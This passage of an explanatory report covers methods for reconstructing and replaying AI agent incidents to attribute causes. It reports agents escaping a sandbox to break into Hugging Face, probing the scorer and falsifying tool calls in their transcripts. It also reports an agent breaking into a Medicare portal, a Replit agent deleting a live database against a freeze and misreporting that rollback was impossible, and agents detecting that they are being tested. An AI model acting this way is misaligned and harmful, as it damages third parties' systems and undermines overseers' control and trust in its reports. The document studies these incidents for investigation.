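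Runs with repeated logins were the hardest to restore. Under the declared settings, 1 of the 30 runs with at least two login requests matched, compared with all 41 runs with one or none. When the generator was reset before each step, 27 of the 30 matched. The logins may not be the only cause, because these 30 runs include every run that used several apps, and long runs also matched less often. Keeping only the runs that passed the strict test would leave an investigator mainly with simple ones, which could bias any conclusions.

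### Hidden codes and login tokens

Only one run with repeated logins matched under the declared settings, and that match was misleading. The run contained 20 logins but printed only the first token, so the comparison of printed output did not cover the others. The two restorations of this run, one under each condition, matched in output, test results and table contents but differed in the position of the random-number generator and in their login tokens.

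Liu and Lu used this run for two experiments. In the first, both restorations received an identical request to email a password-reset code. Both printed the same success response, but they stored different codes because each drew its code from a different place in the random sequence. When Liu and Lu set the generator to a common seed just before the request, the stored data matched as well. This happened in both repetitions.

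Either code would work for a user who requested one, so the difference may not matter to a new run. It does matter if the agent's history already contains the original code. Suppose the shop's agent read a confirmation code from an email at step 20, and the copy has generated a new one. An agent restarted after step 20 would enter the old code and the copy would reject it, which didn't happen in the original run.

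The second experiment was the logout test. Restoring with the declared settings produced different tokens, while resetting the generator produced the same token every time. Only the restoration with different tokens still accepted a request made with the first token. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing the databases could not reveal this difference.

Liu and Lu then assigned the tokens themselves. Both restorations refused the request when the token was shared, but accepted it and stored the new playlist record when the two tokens differed. Whether the tokens matched therefore explains the different responses. The result for different tokens comes from one completed pair of runs, because a technical fault stopped the second pair.

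They also found that the timing of a check can change its result. AppWorld's grading program can make the database export function read from another copy. Exporting after grading would have reduced the number of matching runs from 42 to 35 under the declared settings, and from 68 to 58 with the generator reset. The original data was intact in all ten runs lost from the 68. Investigators should therefore save the state they want to compare before running anything that evaluates it.

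These rates shouldn't be used to predict results for a current system. The runs came from a version of GPT-4o released in May 2024, one agent program and one early version of AppWorld, and many belonged to the same families of tasks. Liu and Lu also don't know how the original program handled its random numbers. Resetting the generator before every step reproduced most of the log, but the original program may not have done this. In 12 runs that Liu and Lu chose from the Berkeley leaderboard, every check matched. Because they re-executed recorded code, the study can't show how a live agent would react to a changed expiry time or a refused token. The hidden state is ordinary, though, since most business software has login tokens, one-time codes and some data that exists only in memory.

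### A procedure for the shop

The shop could test its reconstruction as follows:

1. Before restoring anything, write down which results to compare, which differences to ignore and what rate of divergence would be acceptable. Expiry times can go on the list of ignored differences. Customer statuses and payment dates can't.
2. Rehearse the restoration on new runs of the agent in an isolated copy. Snapshot each run at a random step, let a fixed script continue in the live copy, then restore the snapshot and run the same script there. The script should include failed calls and a second login.
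3. Restore the incident and read the state back through the database server and the billing client. Compare the row counts and checksums with the backup. Save this copy before any further check.
4. Replay the recorded actions in a second copy and compare every result. To test a restart at step 12, restore that step and also replay steps 12 to 40, because the original run's later results are the only available record of how the real situation responded.
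5. Rebuild the agent's sandbox in a different way, for example by re-executing the prefix if the first version came from a snapshot. Two versions from different sources are less likely to share an error.
6. Take new actions in disposable copies of both versions. Print the current folder, look up customers whom the agent never queried, log out and in again, and delete one account.
7. Plant errors and repeat the tests. The shop could change one payment date, remove a cached API answer and move the random-number generator forward by one. Any planted error that passes shows where the test needs another action.

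If a check fails, investigators should look for the cause before they adjust the comparison. They may find it in the log, for example if two commands ran at the same time and finished in a different order. If they can't explain the mismatch, they should report it and restart from a point before the affected step, provided they can still answer their question from there.

### Reading zero divergences in 24

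Suppose the shop does 24 rehearsals and every restored run matches its live counterpart. This is the same count that Pakhomov and Nijkamp got after restoring the random-number position. The true rate of divergence could still be above zero. If that rate is U, the chance of 24 matches in a row is (1 − U)²⁴. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the value of U at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

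(1 − U)²⁴ = 0.025

U = 1 − 0.025^(1/24) ≈ 0.14

The result is therefore compatible with about one restoration in seven behaving differently from the original. The shop would need 72 rehearsals without a divergence to bring the limit below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1%.

Unfinished rehearsals can considerably change the estimated divergence rate. If the shop started 26 rehearsals and two crashed during restoration, the crashes may have the same cause as a divergence would. Counting them as divergences changes the result from 0 in 24 to 2 in 26 and raises the upper limit from 14% to about 25%. The certificate should report both figures.

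The calculation assumes that the rehearsals are independent random draws from all the restorations the shop cares about. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's 24 states were every combination of chosen areas, sizes and points, and they warn that their design doesn't meet this assumption when they give the 14% limit. The shop comes closer to meeting it if it picks tasks and restart steps at random, but rehearsals on ordinary days include no outages, so an error that arises only when the billing API times out could be missing from all 24 rehearsals.

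Restoring the incident itself 24 times would not help. If the backup lacks one customer's payment, all 24 copies lack it, so the 24 matches amount to one observation.

The limit also applies only to the actions that the script took. A model may take others, and a small difference that the script missed could change what the model does. When an agent in a rerun takes an untested action, such as opening the provider's status page, the shop should repeat that action in a fresh copy and compare the response with any existing records before counting the run.

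## How reconstruction errors distort the attributed cause

A reconstruction can contain errors and still lead to the right cause. Errors distort the attribution when they change how reruns with the suspected cause compare with reruns without it.

### When errors cancel

Let p₁ be the rate of harm with the suspected cause and p₀ the rate without it, both starting from the same state. The effect of the cause is p₁ − p₀. In an imperfect reconstruction the two rates are off by errors e₁ and e₀, so investigators measure

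(p₁ + e₁) − (p₀ + e₀) = (p₁ − p₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

The bias in the measured effect is the error in the rate with the cause minus the error in the rate without it. Suppose the true rates are 60% and 10%, and outdated payment dates in the restored table add ten points to both. The shop measures 70% and 20%, so the measured effect is still 50 points, which is correct. If the outdated dates raise the rate only when the manager has approved, the shop measures 70% and 10% and overstates the effect by ten points.

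A reconstruction error rarely shifts both rates equally when they are far apart. An error that makes the agent more cautious can lower a 60% rate by up to 60 percentage points, but a 10% rate by at most 10. Such errors tend to narrow the gap between the rates, which makes a real cause look weaker than it is.

Even the form of the reconstruction can change what a model does. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models household and laboratory tasks with a hidden hazard, such as putting a Salmonella culture into a fridge meant for reagents. The models chose the unsafe action in 14% of episodes when they answered a written question about an imagined robot and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm, although both versions gave the same information about the hazard. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while three closed-weight models showed no measurable increase. After refusing, models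 also gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat. An investigator who describes an incident in writing and asks the model what it would do could therefore misjudge both the rate of harm and the influence of a human's approval.

Nobody can calculate e₁ or e₀ for a single incident. The original run provides one outcome with the cause present and none without it, because the shop's agent never ran under the same conditions without an approval. Even for p₁, that one outcome is weak evidence, since the shop chose to investigate this run because it ended badly. If the shop does a similar cleanup every month, one disaster in a year would be consistent with a rate of 8%.

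A developer with millions of conversations can check its reconstructions against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had new OpenAI models write the next response in conversations from an earlier model, and later compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute this mainly to differences between the test and real environments. They also found that errors from the environment and from using older conversations could partly cancel, so a forecast may be right by accident.

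### Three versions of the billing API

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the manager's approval mattered. Its engineers restart the agent just before step 12, when it first queries the billing API. In half of the reruns the manager's stub returns "fine, go ahead", and in the other half the agent learns that nobody has replied. A rerun counts as harmful if it deletes paying customers' accounts. The table gives invented results for three versions of the API stub.

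| What the API returns | Harm with approval | Harm without approval | Measured effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original false answer, "inactive" | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 50 points | 32 to 64 |
| Today's correct answer, "active" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 1 of 50 (2%) | 6 points | −4 to 17 |
| An error message | 15 of 50 (30%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 4 points | −13 to 21 |

The intervals, calculated with Newcombe's method, cover only the chance variation between reruns.

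With the false answer restored, the approval clearly matters, and the shop would change what its managers see before they approve a deletion.

With today's answer, the agent learns that the customers still pay and leaves nearly all of them alone, so an approval can change little. Compared with the faithful version, the rate is 52 points too low with approval and 8 points too low without it, which biases the approval's estimated effect by −44 points. The shop would conclude that the approval hardly mattered and that the deletion was a fluke.

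The error message causes some reruns to stop because the payment check has failed, which lowers the deletion rate with approval by 30 points. Other reruns use the last-login dates in the accounts table instead and apply the retention policy without waiting for the manager, which raises the deletion rate without approval by 16 points. The resulting bias is −46 points. The shop would conclude that its agent deletes accounts whatever the manager answers, and would take away the agent's access.

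More reruns would narrow the intervals around 6 and 4 points without exposing either mistake, so the wrong conclusions would look better supported.

Both faulty stubs are easy to build by accident. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that records and replays agent runs. By default, it takes the model's responses from the record but sends tool calls to the live environment, so the billing provider would return today's answer. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends live reruns for verifying that a problem has been resolved, which is different from explaining the problem. Stubs that engineers write from a service's documentation can return error messages. In tests with tools from the workplace app Lark, *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that such stubs returned generic errors instead of the server's specific ones. A stub can also fail because it lacks a customer who existed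 in the original.

The wrong stub can also mislead the shop about what information its agent had. The original agent had no sign that the API was failing. In the reruns with an error message, the agent receives notice that its check has failed, and it still deletes paying customers' accounts in 28 of 100. An investigator reading those transcripts might wrongly conclude that the original agent, in the terms of Wang and colleagues, saw the hazard and acted anyway.

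The opposite mistake is just as possible. Suppose the provider's help page did carry an outage notice that morning, and the agent read it and deleted the accounts anyway. If the shop restores an archived copy without the notice, it will conclude that the agent deleted the accounts because nothing warned it. The shop may then spend money on adding a warning like the one the agent already ignored.

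### Agents that recognise a test

The agent may also notice it is in a reconstruction. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the cues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports similar cues from earlier work, including tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges.

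An incident rerun has an advantage here because its history is real. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model write the user's next messages and the tool results. A judging model compared a subset of 90 continuations with other real sessions and preferred the continuation 42% of the time. It preferred the continuations' source sessions 43% of the time and scenarios invented from scratch 29% of the time. The agent questioned whether it was in a test in 5 of all 900 continuations, a rate no higher than in untouched sessions. One agent noted that an invented checksum looked like a "fake mocked value", a detail that a hastily built stub might also contain.

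An agent can infer from small technical flaws that it is in a simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents that watched over a simulated crew inferred this from sensor clocks that started at zero, placeholder names, and two readings with the same timestamp. After the experimenters corrected these flaws, the agents no longer described their surroundings as a simulation in their reports.

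An agent may suspect that its surroundings are not real even if it never says so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained not to mention tests in its reasoning, although it can still infer from a prompt that it is being tested. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model.

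So an investigator cannot assume that an agent always behaves better when it recognises a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, made simulated safety tests harder to tell from real use. Worrying behaviour became more common in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and less common in GPT-5.5. Recognising the tests may explain only part of these changes, because the more realistic tests also contained subtler requests and less pressure. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour had been drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, which the more realistic tests no longer provoked.

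The distortion is easy to calculate if one knows how often recognition happens. Let a be the share of reruns in which the agent recognises the reconstruction, r its rate of harm in those reruns, and p its rate otherwise. The measured rate is

q = (1 − a) · p + a · r

Suppose the agent recognises 40% of the reruns as reruns and deletes in only 5% of those, with or without approval. If the true deletion rates are 60% with approval and 10% without, the measured rates will be 38% and 8%. The approval then appears to raise the deletion rate by 30 percentage points instead of 50, even though the agent recognises reruns equally often in both conditions.

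Recognition can also make an approval appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the deletion rate is 40% with and without an approval. The recorded reply looks natural, and the agent recognises 10% of those reruns. The replacement reply contains a placeholder name, and the agent recognises 50% of those. With r again at 5%, the measured rates are 36.5% and 22.5%, and the shop attributes the 14-point difference to the approval when the placeholder name caused it.

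The shop could discard the reruns in which the agent voices suspicion, but the data would still include reruns in which the agent was suspicious and didn't say so. Discarding reruns might also remove those in which the agent was most attentive, and so most likely to also notice the outage.

### A corrected history in a damaged world

An edit can put the agent in a situation that no run could have reached. For example, investigators might correct the API's false answers in the history but leave the accounts marked as inactive in the database. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such a combination "off-support".

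The direction of the bias depends on whether the agent trusts the history or the database. Suppose that, with the manager's approval in place, the agent deletes in 60% of reruns with the original history and database, and in 8% when investigators correct both. If they correct only the history, the agent may trust the marks in the table and still delete in 35%. The shop would then attribute 25 percentage points to the false answers, when their full effect is 52. A different agent might conclude from the contradiction that the database is corrupted and never delete, which would raise the measured effect to 60 points.

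Inherited damage alone can strongly affect an agent's results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents repair several bugs in the same project one after another. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the experimenters reset the project to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when the agents continued from their own earlier work.

Investigators can avoid the mismatch by correcting the agent's history and the external state together. If the error has affected too much to correct, they have to restart from a point before it, which gives the agent more opportunities to diverge from the original run for unrelated reasons.

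The edit should also change only the suspected cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that presented the same wrong statements either as the model's own thoughts or as material from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing only the source shifted the rate at which models explicitly corrected the statements by 23 to 93 points. A manager's reply that originally arrived as a tool result therefore has to arrive as a tool result in the rerun. If investigators remove a long page from the history, they should replace it with neutral text of the same length, because the length of a history can also affect a model's behaviour.

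### Studying only what can be replayed

The distortions described so far arise within a single incident. When an operator or a regulator draws conclusions from many incidents, those conclusions also depend on which incidents investigators managed to replay. Most of the failures that Liu and Lu could replay under the declared settings were simple, with at most one login.

Suppose a regulator collects 100 incidents, of which investigators can replay 60. Failures of outside services caused 20% of the replayable incidents but 70% of the others, because an outage is hard to reproduce. Across all 100, such failures caused

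0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%

of the incidents, twice the share among the replayable ones. A regulator who looked only at the replays would put too much of the blame on the agents.

It is unknown whether real collections have this bias. Liu and Lu point out that dropping cases distorts a comparison of debugging methods only if the methods' relative performance differs between the retained and excluded cases, and they measured only which cases could be replayed. Similarly, dropping incidents distorts the share attributed to each cause only if the mix of causes differs between the two groups. A regulator can at least publish the number of incidents that nobody could replay, along with information from their logs, such as timeouts or the number of outside services involved.

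### Placebo reruns in a world that always answers the same way

Restarting an agent can change the outcome even if investigators edit nothing, because the model makes new random choices. In the shop's case, the original run did harm, and so did 10% of the reruns without the approval. If the shop compared the two, it might treat the original run as a 100% harm rate and attribute 90 percentage points to the approval. The correct comparison is with placebo reruns, which go through the same restoration but keep the approval. Of these, 60% did harm, so the approval raised the harm rate by 50 percentage points.

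*ReplayRCA* builds this comparison into its scoring. A language model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. After the usual byte-for-byte check of the restored steps, the original agent continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own action. The score is

success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

One case shows why the subtraction is necessary. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. One model proposed changing a refund amount at step 42. All five continuations failed after the change, while three of five succeeded in the placebo, which kept the agent's own refund. The change was probably harmful, but without the placebo it would have looked merely useless. But with only five continuations on each side, chance alone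 can move a score by 20 points or more.

The evaluation kept only runs that ended the same way in at least four of five restarts. This left 103 of 143 candidates, including the 62 stable failures. When Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, proposed the replacements, 55.8% of continuations succeeded. Its score after subtracting the placebo was 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). The differences between the models were too small to rank them.

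A control procedure picked a random step and repeated the agent's own action there. The continuations succeeded 27.7% of the time, presumably because many restarts came early enough for the agent to avoid its mistake. Subtracting the placebo result left the control with a score of −0.6 points. Without a placebo, an investigator would have credited all of these successes to the supposed repair, which left the agent's action unchanged.

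Selecting only stable runs makes results clearer but excludes intermittent failures. The researchers also tried to collect stable failures from a stronger agent, built on Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 first attempts they found three failures that recurred on fresh attempts, but after a restart, 60%, 80% and 80% of these runs' continuations succeeded, so none qualified. Serious incidents with capable agents may well be unstable in this way. Investigators would then need many more than five reruns to measure a cause.

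The simulated retailer in *ReplayRCA* is also easy to restore. Its entire state is one data structure, and each tool's result depends only on that state and the tool's arguments. When an agent in a rerun asks something that the original agent never asked, the simulation computes the correct answer. No customer changes an order in the meantime, and no service has an outage. The agent's instructions state that nobody will answer questions, so the experimenters need no stand-in for a manager. The only remaining errors here come from the model's random choices, and a placebo controls for those well. In the shop, by contrast, the placebo reruns would use the same wrong API stub as the edited ones. The comparison of 4 harmful reruns in 50 with 1 in 50 already includes a placebo, and it still does not show the effect of the approval.

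### Two causes that need each other

Shah's software for redoing individual steps of a run, Causal Agent Replay, avoids the problem of changing real systems by leaving tools with side effects out of scope. Its demonstrations use mocked tools that return reproducible results. Its numerical tests use small invented causal models with known answers, so they confirm the calculation but don't test whether a real incident can be restored.

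One of these tests involves harm that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Studying each step alone counts the same harm twice. Causal Agent Replay instead uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. It assigned shares of 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and almost nothing to a third. The shares totaled 0.909, close to the true value of 0.91.

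The shop can apply the same averaging to its two suspected causes, since the reruns with today's answer show what happens without the false data. The harm rate is 2% with neither cause, 8% with the approval alone, 10% with the false data alone and 60% with both. Taken separately, the approval adds 50 points and the false data adds 52, which is far more than the 58 points they add together. The Shapley values are

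approval: ½ × [(8 − 2) + (60 − 10)] = 28 points

false data: ½ × [(10 − 2) + (60 − 8)] = 30 points

These figures help divide responsibility, for instance between the shop and its billing provider, but are less useful for choosing a repair because removing either cause would prevent most of the harm. The figures also depend on four rates instead of two, so an error in any of the four restored situations changes the result.

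### Reporting a range of effects

A placebo controls for chance and the effects of restarting, but not for errors in the reconstructed state. Investigators have to vary any state that may be wrong and see how much the effect changes. If the shop does not know what its API returned, it should run both conditions with each of the three stubs and report all three effects, which are 50, 6 and 4 points. Because these differ so much, the shop should next establish what the API returned. If the provider's logs confirm that it returned normal-looking false answers, the shop can discard the other two rows.

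The number of reruns grows quickly with the number of uncertain items. Four items with two plausible versions each make 16 combinations, and running each combination 50 times in each of two conditions takes 1,600 reruns. Changing one item at a time from a chosen starting point takes only 500, but it can miss effects that appear only when several items change together. For example, if the shop starts from today's correct API answers, the agent hardly ever deletes anyone, so changing the manager's reply will seem to matter little. Investigators should at least test combinations of the items that the agent weighs in the same decision.

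They can also calculate how much damage guessed responses could have done. As with stopped reruns, they treat the outcome as unknown whenever a rerun contains a response marked as invented or inferred. Suppose the results with the false API answer looked like this:

| | Reruns | Harmful reruns without guessed answers | Reruns with guessed answers | Possible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With approval | 50 | 25 | 8 | 50% to 66% |
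| Without approval | 50 | 3 | 12 | 6% to 30% |

The possible effect ranges from 50 − 30 = 20 points to 66 − 6 = 60 points, before allowing for chance. The approval therefore mattered even if every guess misled the agent in the way least favourable to that conclusion. If the agent had received guessed answers in 30 of the 50 reruns without approval, the range would have included zero, and the shop would have needed better records to assign blame.

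This calculation assumes that all the unmarked responses were correct and that the agent believed the reconstruction was real. Investigators can test the second assumption by mixing transcripts from reruns with real ones and asking the same model to tell them apart. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat agents' unprompted remarks about tests as a lower bound on how well they recognize tests, and their ability to spot a test when asked as closer to an upper bound.

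Giving a simulator better material makes its responses harder to tell from real ones, but they can still be false. Williams and colleagues had a model simulate tool responses in coding sessions, and a second model mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A stub that convincingly reports "active" for a customer whom the API would have reported as inactive passes this test and still biases the estimated effect.

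A range can't cover a possibility that nobody thought of. The report should therefore list which state the shop varied, which it held fixed without confirmation, and how many reruns stopped or crashed in each condition. When the range stays wide, the shop can choose a repair that does not depend on knowing the cause. For example, a limit that blocks any deletion of more than 100 accounts would have prevented the loss of 4,000 with each of the three API stubs, whether or not the manager's approval was a cause.

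## What could be reconstructed in three real incidents

The shop's investigators know which parts of their reconstruction are uncertain and can vary them. In real incidents, much of the evidence belongs to someone else, and the public often gets only summaries. The three cases are a database deletion that the user soon discovered, a break-in that left over a million message entries, and an intrusion that went unnoticed for almost two months.

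### Replit: a rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to freeze all changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent told him that a rollback could not recover the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable, confirmed that backups existed and said Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

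The outside state here was mainly the database, the agent's connection to it and Lemkin's instructions. The rollback proves that an earlier version of the data survived, but not that it matched the database just before the deletion. The rollback may also have overwritten the state the agent left the database in, as Replit's recovery of live data does today.

The exact moment matters because the agent told Lemkin that it had seen empty query results and panicked. If the table still had its rows at that point, the empty results must have come from something else, such as a faulty query or a connection to the wrong database. If the table was already empty, the data loss began earlier than the agent claimed. Querying the restored table can't settle this, because a correct query would now return rows. Investigators would need the original query and its result. Without them, the only evidence for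 the explanation is the agent's own account, and the agent was wrong about the rollback.

Neither Lemkin nor Replit appears to have published the full trajectory or a rerun. The replication by Wang and colleagues supports Masad's repair, because models wiped live records only when the project's tests ran against the live database. An agent without access to that database can't delete it, whatever its reasons. But the replication doesn't test the agent's explanation, because it varied the database connection and not the query results.

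### Hugging Face: other agents as outside state

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped their isolated environment, found exposed credentials on the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

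Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an internal software repository, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

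Each agent's outside world included the other agents, so to find out why an agent joined, investigators have to restore the messages it could read then. OpenAI copied the repository's contents on 20 July. About 1.2 million entries in the copy belonged to the main message board. Most were fragments of files, and about 63,000 were separate messages. The copy lacks an earlier board because OpenAI switched to an empty repository on 6 July, after agents compromised the old one. OpenAI says it preserved the old repository's storage, but nearly all the data that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dates from 7 July or later.

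The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time, for example in a web server's response. When they hid known times and estimated each one from its neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The board received roughly ten messages and files a minute on average, so a 12-second error adds or removes about two of them. The error doesn't affect the messages an agent opened, because their text is in its transcript, but it does affect what else the agent could have opened.

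The selection of transcripts mattered more. The first 285 or so came from a search for signs of the intrusion and covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues tested the combined set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent action that produced each one. They found the action for 93 messages. For another six, they could identify only the agent. With a sample of this size, the true share of messages traceable to an action could be from about 86% to 97%.

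The fuller set also showed that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a recorded command or result differ from the real one. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but an investigator who re-executes the commands in such a transcript could rebuild a state that never existed. The agent-visible history is more reliable, because the technique did not let an agent see any output missing from its transcript. The investigators also estimate that container resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

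According to early accounts, the agents were looking for answers to their tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one published account was later edited to soften the claim about answer keys. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

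Wijk and colleagues base this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose a primary motive for each agent, it put about 60% in the first group and 30% in the second. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels in detail, and they think the two motives are often hard to tell apart. Some of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

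Even correct labels would establish only what the agents wrote before joining. A rerun could test whether they joined because they believed the scorer read transcripts. That belief came from their reading of the ExploitGym paper. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so restoring it would not recreate the belief. Investigators would have to restore the paper and the board's messages about the scorer, then let each agent choose again whether to join. In half of the reruns, they could add a message stating truthfully that the scorer ignores transcripts. They would not need Hugging Face's servers to test this choice.

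Wijk and colleagues describe no such rerun. They could not query the internal research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced at least 122 of the transcripts, but a result for that model might not hold for the internal model, which was behind most of the attack.

Wijk and colleagues' broader explanation, that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, is even harder to test. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Investigators would have to compare groups of agents with and without impossible tasks, and each group would count as only one observation because its agents influence one another. Investigators would also need Hugging Face's systems as they were at the time. Hugging Face has since closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the compromised machines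 and replaced credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Training may have contributed too. OpenAI says its internal research agents had trained during a period when an earlier message board was in use. Investigators cannot test this cause by restoring the outside world, because every rerun would use the model produced by that training. They would have to compare versions of the model from before and after the training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such links to training, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

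### Medicare: what 83 days can do to the evidence

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal of the Australian agency Services Australia. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then made the Medicare server run instructions sent through the public interface, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

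Accounts differ on basic facts. Information Age dates the access to about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, while Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives 18 June. Both dates may be right, because 4 a.m. there is 18:00 UTC on 18 June. Bot Mutiny reports four affected government systems, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports three websites. Investigators would have to settle both points before deciding what to restore.

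The table combines dates from Information Age and Bot Mutiny.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date, after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency reads the email |
| 14 September | 87 | Staff are testing the vulnerability and hardening their systems |
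| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 22 September | 95 | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

If the portal's logs had a 30-day limit, they would have expired before OpenAI noticed anything. With a 90-day limit, they would have expired on 17 September, a week after the email and five days before the agency asked for details. Both limits are hypothetical. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the access. OpenAI's transcript may therefore be the only detailed record of what happened.

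The portal also had 12 weeks to change. The agency confirmed the vulnerability in September, which made OpenAI's account more credible but didn't establish which files and statistics were on the server in June. Staff had to harden the server, but doing so changed the state that a rerun would need, so they should have copied the server first. If the agent's test file was still there, its creation time could have confirmed the access date independently of OpenAI.

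ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". This doesn't explain why the agent went from a failed request to a break-in. Perhaps the failure at the first institute led it to look for a way around the restrictions. Investigators could test this by restarting just before that failure, with a stub that supplies the requested data in half of the reruns. If the agent then sent requests that aren't in the transcript, investigators couldn't try them on the live sites without risking another intrusion.

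Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government appears to have published a rerun. The government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review on 10 November but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Later that month, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response. These messages help date the delays, but they cannot replace the agent's transcript or the server's logs.

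OpenAI told the government that it had spent the weeks between discovery and notice validating and investigating the facts, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short warning on 12 August would have been more useful for reconstruction than a detailed email four weeks later, because the agency could have copied its logs and server while OpenAI was still checking. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes Australia's plan to make AI companies report such incidents, though a deadline will help preserve evidence only if it starts early.

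### What the surviving evidence can answer

The table applies the four questions a rerun can address to the public record of each incident.

| Question | Replit | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | Known only from excerpts that Lemkin posted | Mostly known to investigators, with gaps from resets | Known only from summaries |
| Which step mattered? | Needs the full session and a snapshot from before the deletion | Testable in part with GPT-5.6 Sol | Needs OpenAI's transcript, the same model and the websites' June responses |
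| Did a given input cause the act? | The role of the empty query results is untestable without the query record | The belief about the scorer is testable with GPT-5.6 Sol only | The failed data request is testable only with stubs |
| Would the harm recur in the same situation? | Replications suggest that similar harm can recur | Needs the main model, a whole group of agents and Hugging Face's old systems | Needs the portal as it was in June |

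In both OpenAI incidents, the evidence was split between the developer, which had the transcripts, and the victim, which had the servers. Hugging Face at first did not know which model had attacked it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported, but it had recovered a log of 17,613 actions, by Dubach's count. Investigators could compare that log with the agents' transcripts to look for falsified tool calls, since editing a command in a transcript does not change the victim's record of the action.
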